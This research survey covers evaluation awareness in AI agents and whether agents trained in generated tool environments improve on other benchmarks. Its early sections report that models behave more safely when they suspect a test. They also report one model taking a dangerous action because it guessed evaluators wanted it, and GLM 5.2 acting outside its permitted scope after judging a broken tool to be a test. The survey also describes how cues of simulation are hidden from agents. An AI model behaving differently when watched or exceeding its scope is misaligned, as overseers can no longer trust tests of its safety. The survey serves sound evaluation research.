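Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported the basic problem in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and Williams and colleagues borrowed that paper's detection test to check their simulation. They measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

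| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84% to 76.0% |

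The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole conversation afterwards and classified it as a test or real use. Its near-perfect rate on traditional tests shows that they are easy to recognise, but not that the tested model recognised them while working. In capability tests, such as coding benchmarks, the team found no reasoning that mentioned an alignment test. The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it wrongly flagged came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

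Deployment simulation does well on these measures because each conversation begins with a real person's messages. A generated meeting environment has an invented company and precise requests instead, which probably make its results closer to those of the traditional tests. Williams and colleagues did not test one, so its rate is unknown.

Real use can also look like a test to a model. In a reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a commenter says that even in real deployments, models grow suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. The commenter believes this is why awareness of being tested was slightly lower in simulation when the team had not simulated the tools. Removing every fault from a test environment could therefore make an agent less suspicious than it would be in deployment.

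### How agents behave when they suspect a test

Studies of agents in 2026 often find that agents behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-response episodes and 6% of multi-step episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it appeared suspicious and 39% of the others.

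If suspicion caused that whole difference and occurred in a fifth of episodes, the test would measure an unsafe rate of 36% instead of 39%. This modest bias would grow as suspicion became more common. But suspicion may not be the cause, since an obviously dangerous request may make a model both suspect a test and refuse. In one episode, the model suspected a test, decided that the evaluators probably wanted the dangerous action, and carried it out.

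*Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a search through 1,680 runs of agents with tools for signs that the agents suspected they were being tested. Most matches for words like "simulation" were ordinary talk about the task. In the clear cases of suspicion, the agent usually refused or completed the task safely, but in one it still did what the test was designed to detect. The search could not detect suspicion that a model did not state or that appeared only in encrypted reasoning.

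Suspecting a test can also make an agent behave worse. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), GLM 5.2 found a broken tool, concluded that the task had been built to test its abilities, and tried creative solutions outside its permitted scope. An agent that believed the company's systems were real might have reported the fault instead. So testers can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour will always be worse than the score suggests.

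Environment builders can at least remove the most obvious cues that an environment is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulated habitat whose agents noticed placeholder names and equipment readings of zero. The team then ran the simulated equipment for 24 hours before each test and made every tool call advance the clock slightly. After these changes, the agents stopped describing the habitat as a simulation in their reports. Words such as "simulated" appeared in only three reports across 672 episodes, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of them.

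The meeting world would need similar care, with believable names, a history of bookings and a clock that moves between calls. A tester should also check the agent's reasoning where it is available, because an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it in its report, and the habitat team's evidence covers only the reports.

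## Whether agents trained in generated environments do better elsewhere

Developers also train agents in generated environments and then test them elsewhere. This gives indirect evidence about the environments, because if practice in one world improves performance in another, the two must have something in common. For example, an agent that practises in the meeting world might learn to look up an identifier before using it and to check that a room is free before booking it. Both habits would help with a real calendar.

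A model can improve on a test that has very little in common with the environment it trained in. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on puzzle games that it had written itself, and its score on a hard science exam rose from 70.4% to 75.8%. Those games would still be a poor test of which of two models knows more physics.

An environment can also be useful for training and still rank agents wrongly. If `create_meeting` wrongly rejected back-to-back bookings, an agent in training would still learn to find rooms and invite the right people, and an occasional unfair failure would do little harm over thousands of attempts. In a test, the same bug would penalise an agent that packs meetings tightly more than one that leaves gaps, which could reverse their order. Training results also compare a model with its earlier self, whereas a tester usually wants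 to compare different models. Training results are therefore weaker evidence of correct ranking than paired runs on simulated and live tools.

### Four training experiments

Two of the four main projects used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its own attempts. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 3,315 tasks in 526 of their Agent World Model environments. In SPADE, a single model writes each environment and a hint, then attempts the environment with and without the hint. Part of its reward for designing the environment is the difference between the two average scores, which favours tasks that are possible but not yet mastered. A full run with tool-use environments uses about 1,200 of them.

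The other two projects used imitation. A strong teacher model completes the tasks, and a smaller student learns to reproduce its successful runs. SynthAPI's students learned from GLM-5.2 in 64 generated apps. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SimSAT, in which GLM-5.1 is the teacher and also writes the tools' responses, with no databases or tool code behind them. The pipeline produced 13,506 runs with 65 invented apps.

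These are the main results for models with eight or nine billion parameters:

| Training | Base model | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | Qwen3-8B | BFCL v3 | 53.8% | 65.9% |
| | | τ²-bench | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| | | MCP-Universe | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| SynthAPI | Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld, challenge set | 26.4% | 77.0% |
| | | BFCL v3, multi-turn | 39.3% | 53.6% |
| | | ASTRA-Bench | 71.8% | 76.8% |
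| SPADE | Qwen3-8B | BFCL v4, multi-turn | 35.4% | 41.8% |
| | | τ²-bench | 26.2% | 29.5% |
| | | ACEBench-Agent | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| SimSAT | Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld, challenge set | 15.4% | 65.4% |
| | | OfficeBench, three-app tasks | 46.4% | 60.0% |

Every score rose, but the size of each gain depends on the untrained model's score, which depends on the test set-up. Two of these projects ran the same untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, on AppWorld's challenge set and got 26.4% and 15.4%.

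### Ten simulated targets and one live one

Ten of the eleven targets in the table are themselves simulations, including AppWorld's imitation apps, τ²-bench's invented customers and OfficeBench's office software. Most of this evidence therefore shows transfer from one simulation to another. Two simulations can both be simpler than real services in the same way, for example by having tools that always respond. An agent that learns to rely on such simplifications would do better in both simulations.

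The exception is MCP-Universe, which *ToolGate* (2026) describes as 231 tasks on 11 real MCP servers. Wang and colleagues left out two types of task, and their reported percentages are consistent with 179 remaining tasks. If that total is right, the 4B model solved 11 tasks before training and 12 after, the 8B model went from 12 to 20, and the 14B model went from 15 to 22. For the 8B model, a rough 95% range for the change in success rate is from a loss of one percentage point to a gain of ten. A task-by-task comparison could narrow this range.

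The improvement varied by task. Across the three model sizes combined, successes rose from 30 to 36 in 120 attempts at financial analysis, from 1 to 6 in 105 attempts at location tasks, and from 2 to 3 in 150 attempts at web search. The small gain on web search is roughly as expected, because Agent World Model's environments leave out information retrieval.

C-World's makers also report a result on MCP-Universe. Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGym*, an alternative name for C-World, trained two models on 1,170 examples and compared them with models trained on Toucan, a set of 119,000 runs collected from real MCP servers:

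| Base model | C-World examples | Toucan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.30% | 15.28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.86% | 6.67% |

The first gap is smaller than a single task, and the second is about five tasks if the models attempted all 231. Matching Toucan with a hundredth of the data is impressive, but it isn't evidence for simulated tools, because the examples came from strong models' attempts at C-World's 50 generated tasks using live tools. Each example covers only the first round of a run, when the agent works out which tools to look for and starts using them.

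### More apps or more tasks

The most systematic study of what to generate is *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, for which SynthAPI's developers trained 849 models of four sizes on different mixes of tasks. The number of training tasks is:

N = A × T × S

A is the number of apps, T is the number of instructions per app, and S is the number of starting databases per instruction. In the meeting world, raising S would mean asking for the same budget follow-up in several companies with different rooms and bookings. A fourth setting, D, controls how much data each database contains, from the minimum upwards.

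The best mix changed with the budget. With up to 512 tasks, the 9B model did best when they came from only eight apps, with one database per instruction. From 4,096 tasks, 64 apps were clearly better, and above that number so were four databases per instruction. The developers then fitted a formula to the results:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)ᵛ

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c₀, c₁, b₀, b₁ and v are constants fitted to the data. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the variety of apps and databases and the amount of data. The second is how close an agent gets to that ceiling as the number of instructions per app grows. The developers fitted the formula to the cheaper training runs and used it to predict the scores of the most expensive quarter. Its average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a formula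 based only on the number of tasks. However, the score combines AppWorld with new SynthAPI apps, so the formula partly predicts how well agents do in environments like those they trained in.

Another experiment compared two mixes with 32,768 tasks each. One had 32 apps and a single database per instruction. The other had 64 apps, four databases per instruction, more data in each and far fewer instructions. Both used the same teacher and the same interface, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mix. These are the scores on AppWorld's challenge set:

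| Model | Untrained | Less varied mix | More varied mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 14.7% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| 9B | 26.4% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| 27B | 61.5% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

Variety helped, especially for the smallest model, but most of each gain appeared with either mix. That larger part could come from what the environments have in common with AppWorld, from the interface, or from the teacher.

### Learning the call format

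An agent can score higher on a benchmark just by learning its format for tool calls. Part of Agent World Model's gain seems to come from this. On BFCL, the 8B model improved by 21 and 14 points on the two groups of single-turn tasks, but by only one point on multi-turn tasks. Before training, it had done worse on tasks with the fewest calls (53.6%) than on those with a medium number (60.0%), an odd pattern that formatting errors could explain.

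Wang and colleagues converted every benchmark to an interface with two tools, one that lists the available functions and one that calls them. During training, they ended a run and penalized the agent as soon as it wrote a malformed call. The 8B model's score on BFCL's hallucination tests fell by almost six points, probably because the penalty also discouraged it from declining to use a tool.

Practice with the format can't explain all of the gains. On τ²-bench, the same model gained 9 points on simple tasks and 4.5 on hard ones. Wang and colleagues also trained the 4B model with three graders. Its BFCL score was 54.9% before training. It fell to 51.9% with a model judge, but rose to 55.7% with a programmed check and to 64.5% with a judge that was also given the database changes. All three versions were trained in the same environments, so if practice with the format were enough, all three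 should have improved.

The training method mattered just as much. In the main experiment, the agent saw only its last three steps while learning. When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model on complete histories, it scored 55.4% on BFCL, 15.9% on τ²-bench and 6.2% on MCP-Universe, nearly the same as the untrained model's scores. An agent's failure to improve on other benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that its training environment is unrealistic.

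### Resemblance between the training tasks and the benchmark

Generated tasks may also resemble a benchmark more closely than they resemble real work. *Position* describes AppWorld as having the agent write Python and look up tool documentation through a helper app. SynthAPI's agents also write Python and look up their tools, and its app categories include shopping, music, finance and messaging, which cover AppWorld's versions of Amazon, Spotify, Venmo and Gmail. But each SynthAPI task uses one app, while the average AppWorld task uses 1.8, so the students had to learn to combine apps some other way.

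Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SPADE's prompt targets the same family of tasks as the benchmarks, though the model never sees the benchmark tasks. They also observe that the 30B model gained most where the benchmark was most like the generated environments, with gains of 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, 5.7 on BFCL and 3.6 on τ²-bench. The 8B model's gains follow the same order, but the 4B model gained most on BFCL.

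EnvScaler may be another case. In Wang and colleagues' tests, its 8B model beat theirs on τ²-bench, 39.4% to 33.5%, but scored below the untrained model on both BFCL and MCP-Universe. EnvScaler builds its environments from existing tasks, which Wang and colleagues suggest overlap with τ²-bench.

Lee and colleagues tested a clearer example, a dataset called Simia whose runs use OfficeBench's own tools. Training on Simia raised Qwen3.5-2B's score on OfficeBench's two-app tasks from 9.1% to 43.4%, but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on AppWorld's challenge set from 15.4% to 0.7%. Format may partly explain the drop, since AppWorld requires Python and OfficeBench requires a different notation. Lee and colleagues had generated SimSAT's runs in both formats.

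Spreading 3,524 runs over twelve domains instead of three raised the 9B model's combined score on AppWorld and OfficeBench from 62.5% to 67.7%. Three domains still produced most of the improvement over the untrained model.

Such differences make it hard to compare whole systems. Liu and colleagues set SPADE beside four earlier ones, copying the scores from their papers. AgentScaler is the system that Fang and colleagues trained on their 2025 environments:

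| System | Size | BFCL v4, multi-turn | τ²-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 8B | 41.8% | 29.5% | 69.0% |
| Agent World Model | 8B | 45.0% | 34.4% | not reported |
| Agent-World | 8B | 44.5% | 54.6% | not reported |
| EnvScaler | 8B | 41.9% | not reported | 72.5% |
| SPADE | 30B | 54.7% | 52.6% | 75.9% |
| AgentScaler | 30B | not reported | 61.8% | 60.0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that their 30B model leads on BFCL and ACEBench-Agent. At 8B, SPADE is last of the four systems in every column, but it is the only one that started from the 35.4% they measured on BFCL for the untrained model, and it gained about six points to reach 41.8%. Agent World Model's 45.0% is only about one point above the 43.9% that Wang and colleagues measured for untrained Qwen3-8B. Three different papers report multi-turn BFCL scores of 41.9%, 45.0% and 51.9% for EnvScaler's 8B model, so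 gaps of a few points between systems tested separately mean very little.

### Copying a strong teacher

A student trained by imitation may be learning the teacher's habits, which could help almost anywhere. GLM-5.1 scores 81.9% on AppWorld's challenge set, so a student that copied its way of working would improve a great deal even if the practice apps were crude. SimSAT's best student reached 65.4%.

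Some transfer occurs without a teacher model to imitate. SPADE's model writes its own environments and hints and learns only from its own attempts. Agent World Model uses GPT-5 to write the environments and grade the runs, but its agents never copy GPT-5's solutions. Their gains at 8B, between 3 and 12 points, are much smaller than SimSAT's 50 points on AppWorld, although the target benchmarks also differ.

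The content of the training examples evidently matters as well as who wrote them. When Lee and colleagues trained the same student models on ToolACE, an older set of synthetic conversations that mostly involve simple lookups, Qwen3.5-9B's score on the challenge set fell from 15.4% to 12.4%.

### Whether the simulated state has to be consistent

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates these explanations. They repeated SimSAT's whole pipeline with a simulator that saw only the current call and the tool's description. It could not remember earlier calls, so a room might be free again straight after the agent booked it. The teacher, the call format and the pipeline stayed the same. These are the scores on AppWorld's challenge set:

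| Model | Untrained | Simulator without memory | Simulator with memory | Share of the gain without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5% | 31.8% | 37.2% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.3% | 49.2% | 53.7% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.3% | 32.0% | 58.8% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.4% | 45.1% | 65.4% | 59% |

Memory helped every model, so the students learned something from a consistent world. But for the three Qwen3 models, more than four-fifths of the gain occurred without consistency and presumably came from the teacher, the format and general practice with tools. Consistency mattered more on OfficeBench, where Qwen3-8B's score on two-app tasks fell from 63.2% to 58.4% after training without it and rose to 78.2% after training with it.

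A simulator that keeps no record of bookings is the clearest case of an environment that is good for training but would be useless as a test. Training in it nearly tripled Qwen3.5-9B's AppWorld score, but it has no final state to grade. Even the full simulator would make a doubtful test, because a model judge found 96.0% of its responses valid but only 88.7% of those that depended on an earlier change.

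Both of SimSAT's benchmarks are simulations, so the experiment leaves open whether consistency helps with live tools. Wang and colleagues come closer to answering that. They trained a second set of agents on the same tasks and toolsets, with GPT-5 writing the tool responses instead of code and a database. Out of 179 live MCP-Universe tasks, the agents solved:

| Model | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5 as the tools | Trained with code-backed tools |
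|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 8B | 12 | 11 | 20 |
| 14B | 15 | 19 | 22 |

The code-backed environments did better at every size, with 54 successes against 41 in 537 attempts. The difference is in the expected direction, but a gap of 13 could be due to chance. Repeating SimSAT's memory experiment with live tools as the target would give a firmer answer.
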